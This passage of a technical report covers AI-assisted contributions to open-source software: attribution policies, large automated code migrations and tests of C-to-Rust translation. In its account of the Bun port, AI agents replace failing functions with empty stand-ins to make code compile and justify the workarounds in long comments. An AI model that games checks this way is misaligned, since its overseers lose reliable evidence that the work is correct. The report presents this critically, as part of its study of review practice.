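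The best argument for a label comes from one of Levin's own patches. An LLM wrote the entire patch, including the description, and Levin submitted it to Linux 6.15 without disclosing this. People reviewed and tested the change, but it still slowed the kernel down. According to the Tom's Hardware article that SoylentNews reposted, Torvalds admitted that the patch had not been properly reviewed, partly because it carried no AI label. This is only one case, and human-written patches can slow the kernel down too. Still, it suggests that some reviewers read more carefully when they know that the submitter may not have thought through every line.

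By October Torvalds was defending the removal. When the developer Laurent Pinchart asked for some other way to set expectations about AI-assisted patches, Torvalds sarcastically told him to stop using compilers and write his patches in assembler. He expects contributors to understand what they submit, whatever tools they used. The comparison with compilers works for responsibility, since a developer should answer for a bug however the code was written, but it is a weaker guide to record-keeping. A compiler's input is the source code, which the project keeps, so anyone can recompile it and check the result. An agent works from a request and a long working session that aren't in the commit, and a second run would probably produce different code.

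Maintainers still want to know how contributors made their patches. The Summit suggested putting this in the *cover letter*, the email that introduces a series of patches. Jeff Layton had proposed the same in July, and Hildenbrand (2026) quotes his message in *Re: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. Layton pointed out that a cover letter, unlike a one-line tag, has room to explain how the contributor used the model.

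### OpenSSL's two conditions

OpenSSL requires more than the kernel ever did. Its policy on AI contributions applies when an AI tool created a "non-trivial" portion of a submission. The contributor must then meet two conditions, and neither is enough alone:

1. The commit message must declare the tool in an Assisted-by trailer of the form `{agent}:{model}`, with the model's version if known.
2. The contributor must have signed the new version of OpenSSL's contributor licence agreement, a contract that sets the legal terms for contributions. In this version the contributor confirms having the right to submit the AI-generated content and accepts full responsibility for it.

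A signature on the old agreement remains valid only for work done without AI assistance. OpenSSL says this is to protect its users, the integrity of its licence and the legal clarity of its code. It also warns that AI tools can produce plausible-looking code that is incorrect or insecure, and it forbids people to submit output they have not read, understood and tested.

The trailer gives information about one commit, while the agreement gives OpenSSL a signed promise to point to if somebody later claims to own the code. Contributors can't fully verify what they are promising, because they can't inspect a model's training data. The policy partly accounts for this with a request not to submit code that they have "reason to believe" reproduces other people's copyrighted material. If a court found that some code was copied, OpenSSL might still have to remove it, even if the contributor had signed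 the agreement.

OpenSSL counts a portion as non-trivial when the tool generated "meaningful code, logic, or documentation". Completing a single line, reformatting and spell-checking are trivial, and contributors who are unsure should declare. This threshold suits copyright, because a single line rarely contains enough original expression for anyone to own, but it is a poor measure of danger. In the door lock's bootloader, adding `+ 1` to one comparison let attackers reinstall old firmware. Autocomplete could have written that line, and its user could reasonably have thought it too trivial to declare. A project can reasonably use OpenSSL's threshold to decide what to record, but it needs a separate rule, based on the consequences of a mistake, to decide what to examine.

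### One commit message, line by line

Suppose the signing library from earlier follows OpenSSL's format and also uses the DCO. Maria Keller, an engineer, asks an agent to replace the outdated random-number function, and her colleague Tom Osei reviews the result. The commit message might read:

```
sign: take random numbers from the operating system

Replace old_random() with getrandom() in the signing code.
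Return an error if getrandom() fails.

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-sonnet-4-6
Signed-off-by: Maria Keller <maria@example.org>
Reviewed-by: Tom Osei <tom@example.org>
```

Tom can learn from the title and description what the change is supposed to do, but they don't prove that it does this or that it does nothing else. The agent may well have written the description too, and if it also weakened a test, Tom could find that out only by reading the diff.

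Tom learns from the Assisted-by line that somebody declared Claude Sonnet 4.6's help. He can't tell whether the model wrote the whole change or only the error message, or see what Maria asked for. Git, the program that stores the history, doesn't check the model's name. A missing line wouldn't prove that Maria had worked without AI.

The Signed-off-by line certifies, in Maria's name, that she may submit the code. The kernel and OpenSSL rules require her to have read the code, but the line is not evidence that she did. It is also weak evidence that she added the line herself, since anybody can type her name. Git can also attach a cryptographic signature to a commit, which shows that the signer had access to Maria's key. If her agent can use that key, the agent could have made the signature.

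Reviewed-by is Tom's statement that he examined the change and sees no serious technical problem left. The line doesn't show how thorough he was, and it goes out of date if Maria edits the code afterwards. None of the lines is a human approval, because none records a decision to merge or release the code. That decision has to be recorded elsewhere, usually on the site that hosts the code.

### Which trailer to use

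Projects have tried several other trailers for AI, each of which makes a slightly different claim.

| Trailer | Claim about the AI | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted-by | It helped | Covers anything from one function to the whole patch |
| Co-authored-by | It is one of the authors | Suggests that it can hold rights and answer for the code |
| Generated-by | It produced the content | Fits badly when a person rewrote half of it |

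GitHub displays people named in Co-authored-by lines as authors of the commit. The kernel's equivalent is Co-developed-by, and under its rules every co-developer must also sign off. An AI can't, so when Levin first tried to disclose a model's help with Co-developed-by, other developers suggested Assisted-by as a better fit. A patch by Hung and Wentland (2026), in *[PATCH v2] scripts/checkpatch*, shows the resulting division of labour. One line declares Claude's assistance, another names Alex Hung as co-developer, and both men sign off. (The patch added a check for the Assisted-by format, so an AI helped to write the check for declaring AI help.)

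Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs*, was an early supporter of the Generated-by label and thought it right to disclose automatically generated code. Konstantin Ryabitsev objected that the kernel had long accepted automatically formatted code and generated tests without a label. A rule for all generated code would cover those too, and a rule limited to AI would need a definition of what counts as AI.

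In *Re: coding-assistants*, Ryabitsev (2026) later suggested what seems to be the most useful variant. He set up his agent to write `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, which records the kind of help. If the brackets list both code generation and tests, a reviewer knows that the code and its tests may share a mistake, which the model's name wouldn't show.

By contrast, Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, forbids contributors to list an AI as co-author or to use trailers such as Assisted-by, though it requires them to disclose AI help, according to *Re: simplify attribution*, a message in the kernel's discussion. The message also favors keeping information about AI help out of the permanent history.

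### How records disappear

Even an honest declaration can be lost before release, because developers often tidy a series of small commits by combining them into one. Suppose Maria's change began as three commits. Claude wrote the first, Maria wrote the second by hand to handle a failure, and a different company's model wrote the third to correct a test. Git's "fixup" command merges the later commits into the first and discards their messages. The combined commit keeps only the declaration of Claude's help, which now covers everything, including Maria's own lines, and the record of the second model is lost.

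Git's "squash" command keeps all three messages by joining them, which can leave an Assisted-by line in the middle of the combined message. Git recognises trailers only in the last paragraph, so a search for trailers will miss that line, though a person can still read it.

People also remove declarations on purpose. In a July message accompanying Brauner's patch, Corbet noted that at least one maintainer stripped Assisted-by tags before applying patches. This seemed to him to undermine the whole policy.

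The kernel's move to cover letters has a similar drawback. A determined investigator can find the emails in public archives, but Git doesn't store cover letters with the code. A company that downloads the kernel for its door lock gets every Signed-off-by line but not the cover letters. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, complains that it will now be hard to tell whether AI introduced a given defect. The objection is fair, but the tags wouldn't have settled the matter either. Only a tenth of changes were tagged, so any comparison of defect rates would have been between the most open contributors and a mixture of everyone else.

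For critical code it seems better to keep the details in a separate evidence file and link it to the commit. Software companies already keep such files to record which components a product contains and how a server built it. One for Maria's change could look like this:

```
{
  "commit": "9e3b5c...",
  "ai_use": [
    {"files": ["sign.c"], "tasks": ["design", "codegen"],
     "agent": "Claude Code", "model": "claude-sonnet-4-6"},
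    {"files": ["test_sign.c"], "tasks": ["tests"],
     "agent": "other-agent", "model": "other-model-2.1"}
  ],
  "session_log": "sha256:77ab01...",
  "human_approval": {"name": "Tom Osei", "time": "2026-11-12T14:05Z"}
}
```

The first field identifies the commit by its hash, a fingerprint that Git computes from the code, its history and the message. Combining commits changes the hash, so the server has to create the file afterwards, or the file will point to a commit that no longer exists in the shared history. The agents should supply the model names, because an engineer who switched between models may not remember which one wrote what. `session_log` is the fingerprint of a stored transcript, which lets an investigator confirm later that nobody has altered the transcript. The company can keep the transcript private if it contains secrets. The server can then refuse to merge any change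 to critical code that lacks the file.

A file like this would also help a branch of the US military meet its duty under Instruction 8430.01 to record models and versions. Brauner's objection to model names carries less weight here. The version may not help a maintainer on the day of the merge, but a company would search for it after learning that one model had a fault. The file's weakness is that it will list no AI when an engineer pastes in code from a chat window in the browser, because that code never passes through the company's agents.

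### How much goes undeclared

Estimating the rate of undeclared AI use from the kernel's tags requires an assumption about how many changes involved AI. At the Summit, Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use LLMs, but many of them won't use one for every patch. If AI helped with a fifth of the changes in the 7.3 cycle, about half of that help went undeclared. The undeclared share rises to about 80% if AI helped with half of the changes, and to 89% if it helped with nine tenths. Even on the lowest of these assumptions, a missing tag is poor evidence that a person wrote the code.

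Some contributors had never read the rule. Others knew it and kept quiet, partly because they feared a backlash against people who use LLMs, and few maintainers asked. Torvalds thought many were ashamed to admit using them. The low disclosure numbers are unsurprising, since contributors could be worse off for disclosing and had nothing to lose by staying silent. Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel should have a Not-assisted-by tag instead, and Arnd Bergmann said he would find it handy for deciding whom to spend time helping. That tag would also rely on honesty, since anyone who wanted Bergmann's help could add it.

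The policies of the kernel, OpenSSL and NLnet Labs, a Dutch developer of internet software, don't mention automatic detectors of AI-written code, and simple arithmetic shows part of the reason. This example assumes a detector that catches 90% of AI-written changes and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Those rates are probably generous for patches of one or two lines, which give a detector little to go on. If AI wrote 5% of the 18,533 changes in the 7.3 cycle, the detector would flag about 834 correctly and 880 wrongly, so just over half of its flags would be wrong. If AI wrote half of the changes, only about 1 flag in 19 would be wrong, but the project would learn little that it didn't already suspect, and some 460 human-written changes would still come under suspicion.

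AI-written code is harder to detect when a person has also worked on it. If Maria rewrites an agent's function line by line, there may be no correct answer to whether AI wrote it. So a detector could at most prompt a maintainer to ask the contributor questions. Its result shouldn't be grounds for rejecting a change, and nobody should skip reading the code because the detector didn't flag it.

### Projects that refuse AI-written code

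Some projects avoid having to label AI-written code by refusing it. NLnet Labs makes software for the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into network addresses. Its *LLM POLICY* (2026), revised on 26 June, requires humans to write all code and documentation. Contributors may use LLMs to analyse or review code if they verify what they report. They must also disclose any LLM they use when they write to the project.

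The ban has one exception. A report of a bug or vulnerability may include a fix that an LLM suggested, because the fix can help the maintainers find the underlying fault. This is practical, but no rule about authorship deals neatly with very short fixes. If a fix is two lines long and there is only one sensible way to write them, a maintainer who has just read it will type the same two lines.

The QEMU project, which develops a program that imitates one computer's hardware on another, based its refusal on the DCO. In June 2025 it adopted a policy of declining any contribution believed to contain AI-generated material. It argued that contributors could not credibly certify their right to submit such material while the copyright and licence status of AI output was unsettled. Contributors could still use AI for research and debugging if none of the output ended up in the contribution. The project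 also invited proposals for exceptions and revisions, so the current policy may differ.

AI-written code raises two doubts about copyright. It might reproduce somebody else's code, which the project would have no right to distribute, or it might belong to nobody, so that the project couldn't enforce its own licence on it. LPAR stresses the second. The US Copyright Office protects only the human contributions to a work and expects applicants to identify the parts an AI generated. LPAR concludes from this that, without records, nobody could claim copyright on the kernel in the United States or enforce its licence there. That goes too far, because people wrote most of the kernel years before these tools existed, and their rights don't depend on how somebody made a patch in 2026. The argument is stronger for a new project that an agent wrote almost entirely.

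A ban also protects maintainers' time, since an agent can produce a patch in minutes that a volunteer may need an evening to discover is wrong. This seems to be NLnet Labs' main concern. Its policy asks people to respect maintainers' time and says that the organisation wants to interact with humans. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) reports that cURL, a widely used data-transfer program, stopped offering rewards for bug reports because of worthless AI submissions. It also lists the NetBSD operating system among the projects with a ban.

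The kernel project tries to shift that work back to the sender. Its guide tells anyone who finds a bug with an AI assistant to try to reproduce it, write and test a fix, and say plainly what they could not test. Early signs suggest the flood of reports is easing. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that one part of the kernel, the Berkeley Packet Filter, recently received more AI-written fixes than AI bug reports. Torvalds thinks most other areas haven't reached that point yet.

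Bans and labels for AI-written code can be useful even though dishonest contributors will ignore them. Critics usually say that nobody can enforce a ban, and Torvalds made the same point about labels in January. Root.cz's *Linus se vyjádřil k AI v jádře* reports him saying that people who send AI junk won't mark it, so the documentation is only for those who act in good faith. But most rules in volunteer projects depend on good faith, including the DCO, which the kernel keeps. A ban also lets a tired maintainer stop reviewing. NLnet Labs can close without warning any submission that breaks its policy, and doesn't first have to show that the code is bad.

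A stronger objection is that a ban turns away a contributor who admits to using an agent and has tested the work carefully, while one who hides it gets a review. Over time, people may learn to hide their AI use, and the project then loses information about which code AI wrote, as well as the contributions it turned away. This would matter a great deal for the kernel, but it matters less for a small team like NLnet Labs, which asks people to discuss new features before they write any code and can get to know its contributors.

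Most projects do not seem to refuse AI-written code outright. A 2026 study of 118 AI policies found that 88 of them, about three quarters, require a human in the loop. The study distinguished policies that put licensing first from those that put oversight first. QEMU's refusal clearly puts licensing first, because it depends on whether anyone can certify the code's origin. The kernel's policy has leaned towards oversight since October, though it kept the DCO. LLVM, a compiler project, also leans that way, requiring contributors to be able to answer questions about their work. OpenSSL's policy combines licensing and oversight.

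The distinction helps predict what would lead a project to change its policy. A court ruling that settled who owns AI output could remove QEMU's reason for refusing it, even if the models became no more reliable. The ruling would make no difference to a maintainer whose concern is whether the person sending a patch understands it.

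## Rewriting code automatically while keeping its behaviour

An *automated transformation* is a change that a program or model makes to existing code. When it covers thousands of files, nobody can explain every line to a maintainer, as the sender of a two-line patch could. But many of these transformations should change only how the software is written, not what it does, so reviewers can use the old program as a reference for how the new one should behave. How far they can trust the result depends largely on how completely they can define and check what counts as the same behaviour.

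### Four kinds of transformation

Transformations that follow *fixed syntax rules* are the easiest to check. An engineer writes a pattern and a replacement, and a tool parses the source code and rewrites every match. For example, if `ready` is a true-or-false value, a rule can safely turn `if (ready) return true; else return false;` into `return ready;`. The oracle is an argument that the rule preserves behaviour, which somebody has to make only once. Comparing the compiled programs byte by byte, as suggested earlier for the edited comment, can often support this argument. When these rules fail, it is typically on code that matches the pattern but means something slightly different. Replacing `square(x)` with `((x) * (x))` works for `square(3)` but makes `square(read_sensor())` read the sensor twice. The tool repeats such a mistake at every match of this kind, but correcting the rule fixes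 them all.

An *interface migration* moves callers from one function or library to another, as when the signing library switched from `old_random()` to `getrandom()`. Somebody lists the callers, works out how the old arguments and errors correspond to the new ones, changes the calls and deletes the old function. The documentation of both interfaces and the callers' own tests serve as the oracle, and neither is complete. The usual failure is in a rare case. Suppose `old_random()` always filled the whole buffer. `getrandom()` can fail, or supply fewer bytes than the caller asked for, and it reports this in its return value. A caller that ignores the value may go on to sign with a partly empty buffer. Ordinary tests won't show this because the call nearly always succeeds. (Replacing RSA signatures with a newer algorithm is harder still, because there the output has to change.)

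*Model-written edits* suit changes that are too varied for a rule. A tool finds the places to change, a language model rewrites them, and a series of checks discards bad attempts. Google uses this method where the surrounding code varies so much that fixed rules are hard to write and maintain, according to Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* The compiler and the tests serve as the oracle, the means of judging whether an edit is correct. The typical failure is a plausible but wrong edit, or a missing one, in code that compiles and that no test exercises.

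*Translation* into another programming language changes every line. A tool or model rewrites the program file by file, and someone repairs the result until it compiles and passes the tests. Engineers can use the old program as the oracle by giving both versions the same inputs and comparing the outputs, which is called differential testing. In principle, this is a better oracle than the one available for an interface migration, because the old program produces an output for almost any input. But engineers can't test every input, and the old program's output may be an accident that nobody wants to keep. Translations typically fail where expressions look alike in both languages but do different things.

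### What callers depend on without a test

Other programs come to rely on behaviour that nobody promised them and that no test mentions. Before a transformation of critical code, it is worth going through at least these:

- The binary interface is the arrangement that lets separately compiled programs work together, including the names of functions and the position of each field in memory. If a field moves by four bytes, an app that nobody recompiled will read the wrong data.
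- Error codes steer other programs. A lock's update script might try again after exit code 2 and give up after exit code 1.
- Stored formats outlive the code that wrote them, so next year's version may have to open a file from 2019.
- Integer width sets the largest number that a variable can hold, and often what happens to a larger one.
- Undefined behaviour is what a C program does where the language standard sets no rule, for example after reading past the end of an array. It may still have done the same thing on every customer's device for ten years.
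- Known bugs can have users too. If a function has always dropped the last byte of a message, another program may add an extra byte to compensate.

Specialists disagree about whether a translation must match the original program where that program's behaviour is undefined. The US defence research agency DARPA runs a programme called TRACTOR to translate old C code automatically into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that C allows. MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the results. Its rules, set out in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026), treat the compiled C program as the reference even when its output comes from undefined behaviour. For now, the automatic scoring leaves out known cases of this. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) counts a difference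 only where the C has no undefined behaviour, because any Rust result is consistent with C code whose behaviour is undefined.

The laboratory's rule seems safer for a company replacing a library inside a door lock, since customers' apps work with the compiled program, not the written standard. But the rule can preserve the vulnerability that prompted the translation. Okhravi and colleagues do not decide which policy is best, though they think changing behaviour without involving the developer is the most dangerous option.

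Bugs raise the same difficulty. Hassnain treats the original C as correct by definition, and therefore counts as defects 12 cases where the Rust follows a bug fix or a recorded expected output instead of the C. In one of these, the Rust corrects a bug in the C. Whether that correction does harm depends on whether anyone relied on the bug, which can't be determined from either program.

### A card number that outgrows its field

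The maker of the door lock numbers its key cards with signed 32-bit integers, which go up to 2,147,483,647. It is running out, so its coding agent widens the card number to 64 bits. The agent converts the database, the card reader and the lock's list of cancelled cards, but it misses one field in the message that tells a lock to cancel a stolen card:

```
int64_t card = cancelled_card();    /* 3000000000 */
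int32_t card_in_message = card;     /* -1294967296 */
```

The smaller field keeps only the lowest 32 bits. In a signed field the top bit marks a number as negative, so the value becomes

$$3{,}000{,}000{,}000 - 2^{32} = -1{,}294{,}967{,}296.$$

C compilers accept the second line, usually without a warning. The lock adds −1,294,967,296 to its list of cancelled cards. When the thief presents card 3,000,000,000, the lock finds no match and opens. The lowest 32 bits of card number 4,294,967,301 are 5, so cancelling that card cancels card 5 and shuts out its holder. A test that cancels card 5 still passes, because small numbers fit in both widths.

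The lock also keeps a log, which it writes to memory exactly as the program holds it:

```
struct entry { int32_t card; uint32_t time; };  /* old: 8 bytes */
struct entry { int64_t card; uint32_t time; };  /* new: 16 bytes */
```

The new entry takes 16 bytes instead of 12 because compilers usually pad it so that the next 64-bit number starts at a multiple of eight. Suppose an old log records card 7 at time 1,700,000,000, counted in seconds since 1970, and then card 9. On an ordinary processor the new program reads the first eight bytes as a single card number:

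$$7 + 1{,}700{,}000{,}000 \times 2^{32} = 7{,}301{,}444{,}403{,}200{,}000{,}007.$$

It then reads the 9 as the time, nine seconds into 1970, and skips the second entry's real time as padding, so it turns two correct records into one incorrect record.

The missed field is a mistake that a test with a large card number would catch. For the log, the company has to decide whether to convert the old logs, add a version number to the format, or keep 32-bit numbers in the log and start a new one for the larger cards. The right choice depends on how many old logs there are and who still needs them, perhaps an insurer or the police, and the source code doesn't contain this information.

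### Google's identifier migrations

Google has made this kind of change on a large scale. Its advertising business identifies users, merchants and campaigns by number. Many of these identifiers were 32-bit numbers, and the company expected to run out of them. Its code uses them in tens of thousands of places, and Nikolov and colleagues report an estimate that converting it all by hand would take hundreds of engineer-years. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier manual migration of a single identifier took about two years.

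The automated process starts when an engineer picks an identifier. An index of Google's code finds everything that refers to it, then everything that refers to those places, up to five steps away. Simple rules pick out the locations that certainly need a change and those that certainly don't, and developers look at whatever the rules can't classify. A version of Google's Gemini model then receives each whole file with suggested line numbers and a short instruction in English. It makes three attempts, and the system picks one of the successful ones at random. A file moves forward only if it passes six checks, which run from cheap to expensive:

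1. The model returned an answer.
2. The answer changes more than spaces and line breaks.
3. The file still parses, and its structure differs from the original.
4. The model, when asked whether the change was necessary, does not answer no.
5. The code compiles.
6. The regression tests pass.

Developers then inspect every change, correct it and send it to the owners of the code for final acceptance.

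The instruction also requires the model to put large identifiers into the tests, such as 10,000,000,001 instead of 1. The door lock's tests needed this change. But somebody then has to inspect the edited tests as well as the program, as with the lock's altered test vector.

Over twelve months three developers completed 39 migrations in 595 changes. The model's share looks different depending on how one counts:

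| Who wrote the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 214 | 36% |
| Model first, then a person | 229 | 38% |
| Person only | 152 | 26% |

Ziftci and colleagues add the first two rows together to report that the model generated 74% of the changes. The model also made 69% of the edits, counted in characters. This figure measures editing effort, not how much of the model's code was kept, because if a developer deletes half of what the model wrote, both the writing and the deleting count. Nikolov and colleagues, who describe the same kind of migration, report that 80% of the modifications were written entirely by AI, but say that in most cases a person had to undo at least some edits that were wrong or unnecessary.

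Both papers report a time saving of about 50%, which the engineers estimated rather than measured. The three developers had also given feedback while the system was being built, and there was no comparison group. The saving is plausible given how much of the typing the model took over, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

People still handled files too large for the model, code in the Dart language (on which the model had had little training), stored test outputs that needed regenerating, and tests that were already failing for other reasons. The changes went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams. For the two largest identifiers, the owners also released the new code slowly and watched for trouble in connected systems, without help from the tool. Slow release and monitoring matter most for hidden compatibility problems, because the search for references stops after five steps and the tests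 cover only what somebody thought of.

Ziftci and colleagues explain the task with the example of an invented toy shop that marks newer products with the top bit of the identifier. A function reads that bit by shifting the number right by 31 places. A 64-bit identifier needs a shift of 63, but the old line still compiles, so the problem is easy to miss. The printed function also has an older bug. Java's `>>` operator copies the sign, so shifting a negative number gives −1. The function compares the result with 1 and therefore never finds a new product. If the 31 were left in place after the move to 64 bits, the function would start returning true for identifiers from 2,147,483,648 to 4,294,967,295. In a real shop, somebody would have to find out whether the badge for new products was ever meant to work, and whether anyone had got used to its absence.

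### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs and packages JavaScript programs, and users download its command-line tool more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. The team kept fixing crashes and leaks caused by memory-management mistakes. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Between 3 and 14 May 2026, Anthropic's Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Zig (not counting comments) into Rust, as Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*.

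Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the discussion became a written porting guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of memory must stay valid and recorded it in a table. Sumner aimed for a mechanical translation that kept the old structure, so that the team could recognise its own code. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time worked through all 1,448 files. One agent wrote each file, two others looked for faults in it and another applied the corrections. In the review method Sumner describes, the reviewers see the change but not the writer's reasoning, and they are instructed to assume that the change is wrong.

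The first complete version did not compile. The agents worked through roughly 16,000 compiler errors, got Bun's commands to start, and then turned to the failing tests. Two days after the first run on the test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

Bun's team had written its test suite in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both the original and the port. On Linux, the suite made 1,386,826 checks in 60,624 tests. Sumner says he skipped or deleted none of them, and he confirmed that they were running. He merged the port once every test passed on all six supported platforms. The model's work cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year by hand.

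For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the agents' output, and when something went wrong he usually changed their instructions instead of repairing the code himself. At one stage the agents got code to compile by replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, and they added long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. He read much of the code side by side with the original, but the change added more than a million lines, far more than one person could read closely in that time.

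By July the team knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and it had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages. Simplified, one of them was:

```
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);          // Zig
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);  // Rust
```

In Zig, `assert` is a function, so the insertion inside the brackets always runs. Rust removes the whole `debug_assert!` line from release builds, including the insertion, so a feature for reloading edited files worked for developers but broke in the released version.

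Another fault occurred when the program decoded certain text with an odd number of bytes. The Zig version ignored the last byte, but the Rust version crashed, so the team changed it to ignore the byte too. A third came from a temporary number that nobody replaced, which reduced the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects needed more. All of these faults had got past more than a million checks.

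The team has since put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review. It also tests the parts that read JavaScript and other formats around the clock on automatically generated inputs, and 100 billion runs have led to around 15 proposed fixes. The Rust version also fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, mostly because Bun still calls C and C++ libraries. The compiler's guarantees are weaker in these blocks.

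Outsiders have confirmed some of this. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's Claude Code, which supports the claim that the port is in wide use. Prisma, a database company that sells a service built on Bun, says the Rust version handled memory leaks and connection failures that the company had encountered in the older version. Neither Willison nor Prisma says how many faults remain. Sumner's release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) list 202 issues as fixed, but this count does little to show how many faults remain in the port, because the project is always fixing older bugs as well.

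This port is the most impressive of its size with a detailed public account, though the account comes from an employee of the company that sells the model. Its approach doesn't carry over easily to critical code. Few firmware projects have a million checks that work in any language, and a Bun user who finds a fault can return to the previous version the same day, which is often harder with critical systems.

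### Measured results on translating C to Rust

Most cryptographic libraries and firmware are written in C, so C-to-Rust translation is closer to what critical software needs. Older translators use fixed rules and produce code that runs, but Hong and Ryu (2025), in *Automatically Translating C to Rust*, point out that this code relies on features whose safety the Rust compiler doesn't check. A company that accepts it therefore gets little of the benefit of switching to Rust. Galois says in *CRISP & CLEAR* that using a model alone leads to compiler errors and invented code. Galois, which leads one of the TRACTOR teams, is developing a two-part tool to avoid the problems of both approaches.

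For TRACTOR, a translation is correct if it gives the same output, error messages and exit code as the C program on every test. Where files matter, it must also make the same changes to them. A translated library must keep the original function names and binary interface, so that it can replace the C version without changes to its callers. This requirement conflicts with the aim of safety, because translating C into safe Rust usually changes the interface, according to Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, and the wrapper that restores the old interface often needs `unsafe` code.

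Test scores can therefore mislead. In at least one case, a team produced a safe function and an unsafe wrapper that did all the work without calling it. The tests would pass, and a reader who looked only at the safe function would wrongly think the code doing the work was safe. Okhravi and colleagues regard full automation as an aspiration and human judgement as still essential.

By September 2026, TRACTOR had released two sets of test programs and three larger projects. *ORBIT* (2026), which describes another translator, notes that the official report on a set of 150 programs combines the teams' results, so it doesn't show which team failed on which program.

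Hassnain provides more detailed evidence from November 2026. Of 34 C-to-Rust translators that use language models, 11 had released both the original C and their Rust in runnable form. Hassnain's scripts generated inputs, ran both versions and compared every output. All 11 systems had released faulty translations, with 160 defects in total, 93 of which caused wrong answers or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had passed 86 of the faulty translations, and for 81 of those, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the fault.

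One of VERT's translations into Rust computes $n^2$ when it should compute $n(2n-1)$. The two formulas agree when $n$ is 0 or 1, but when $n$ is 3 the right answer is 15 and the Rust gives 9. According to VERT's records, the function passed two checks, one that tries many inputs and one that attempts a proof within set limits. In the released code, the first check only replays saved inputs, which hardly any of the programs have, and the second never reaches the line that compares the results.

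Integer width caused a fault in FLOURINE, another of the systems. A C function packs four bytes into one 32-bit number by shifting each to its own position. The Rust translation shifts them while they are still eight bits wide, which has no effect, and then adds them up. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46 it returns 337 instead of 775,475,992. FLOURINE's check had correctly rejected this file, but the released collection listed it as a success. The release process has to make sure that the file it ships is the one that passed, because no improvement to the test would have prevented this mistake.

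The closest evidence on how reliable such scores are for TRACTOR comes from ACTOR, which translates a DARPA test corpus. Hassnain re-tested 149 of its translations and found defects in 36, of which 26 had passed the corpus's hidden tests. In 14 of those 26, the only defects were in how the program read numbers. C's input functions accept " 12" as 12 and 3.14 as the integer 3, whereas Rust's standard function rejects both. After such a translation, a device that had accepted a setting with a stray space for years would start rejecting it.

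For the five systems with the most re-tested translations, the faulty share ranged from 2% to 24%. Those numbers are probably too low, since the scripts missed many of the bugs that Hassnain planted to test them. Claude Code helped sort the differences into defects, and a person independently labelled only a sample of 12. Some of the translations are also old, with one system's coming from GPT-4o, so the rates are weak evidence about the newest models. The findings about the checks should stay relevant for longer, because a stronger model doesn't fix a test that never compares the two programs.

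Translated code needs to be well written as well as correct. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) compared three automatic translators with human translations. None of the translators consistently matched the human versions on every measure of quality, though the human versions also had persistent readability problems.

### When a person must decide what stays compatible

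A team can settle who decides by asking these questions in order and stopping at the first yes:

1. Is the compiled program identical, byte for byte, with the tests and build settings untouched? Automatic checks are enough.
2. Can anything the transformation affects be seen outside the program, for example in a file, a message, an exit code or a call from separately compiled code? A named person must first write down what has to stay compatible, for how long, and which bugs to keep.
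3. Do tests from before the change exercise the altered lines, and has a person reviewed any edits to those tests? Automatic checks can settle compatibility.

If every answer is no, someone has to write the missing tests or read the change. These questions determine only who judges compatibility, and the approval rules for critical code still apply.

Many changes made by fixed syntax rules will stop at the first or third question. If a rule does alter the compiled program, a person can examine the rule once instead of reading a thousand identical edits. An interface migration often needs one human decision that a tool can then apply everywhere. For `getrandom()`, somebody has to choose whether the library waits, tries again or refuses to sign when it can't get enough random bytes. When an identifier grows, a person decides what happens to the old logs and messages, and a model can convert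 the variables that never leave the program.

Translating a whole program always needs a person, because everything users see comes from the translated code. The written list then has to become tests. Hassnain recommends comparing every output of the two versions on inputs the model wasn't given while repairing its work. For critical code the comparison should include exit codes, files and the release build, since Bun's missing insertion didn't show up in debug builds. The list will never be complete. Bun's team decided how to handle an odd last byte only after the new version had crashed on one. Anyone who knew that the old code ignored the byte could have made that decision beforehand in a minute.

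## Replacing a cryptographic algorithm: a worked migration

Bun's team could run one test suite against both versions of its program because the new version was supposed to behave like the old one. A company replacing a signature algorithm can't do that, because the new signatures have to differ from the old ones and the old program will reject them. The old program therefore can't serve as the test oracle, so somebody has to write down what the new one should do.

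### Why organisations are leaving RSA

RSA, one of the most widely used signature algorithms, is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its prime factors. A large enough quantum computer could do this, and could break ECDSA by a similar method. Nobody has built one yet. Google and some other companies think 2029 is possible, but many experts don't expect one until the 2030s, according to National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue*.

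The risk to encryption has already begun, because an attacker can store messages now and decrypt them later. President Trump's order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026) gives this as a reason to act. The risk to signatures will begin only when attackers can forge them. They could then sign malicious software updates that devices would accept. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026) describes long-lived keys, such as those that sign code, as the most exposed. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, aims to finish its own migration by 2029.

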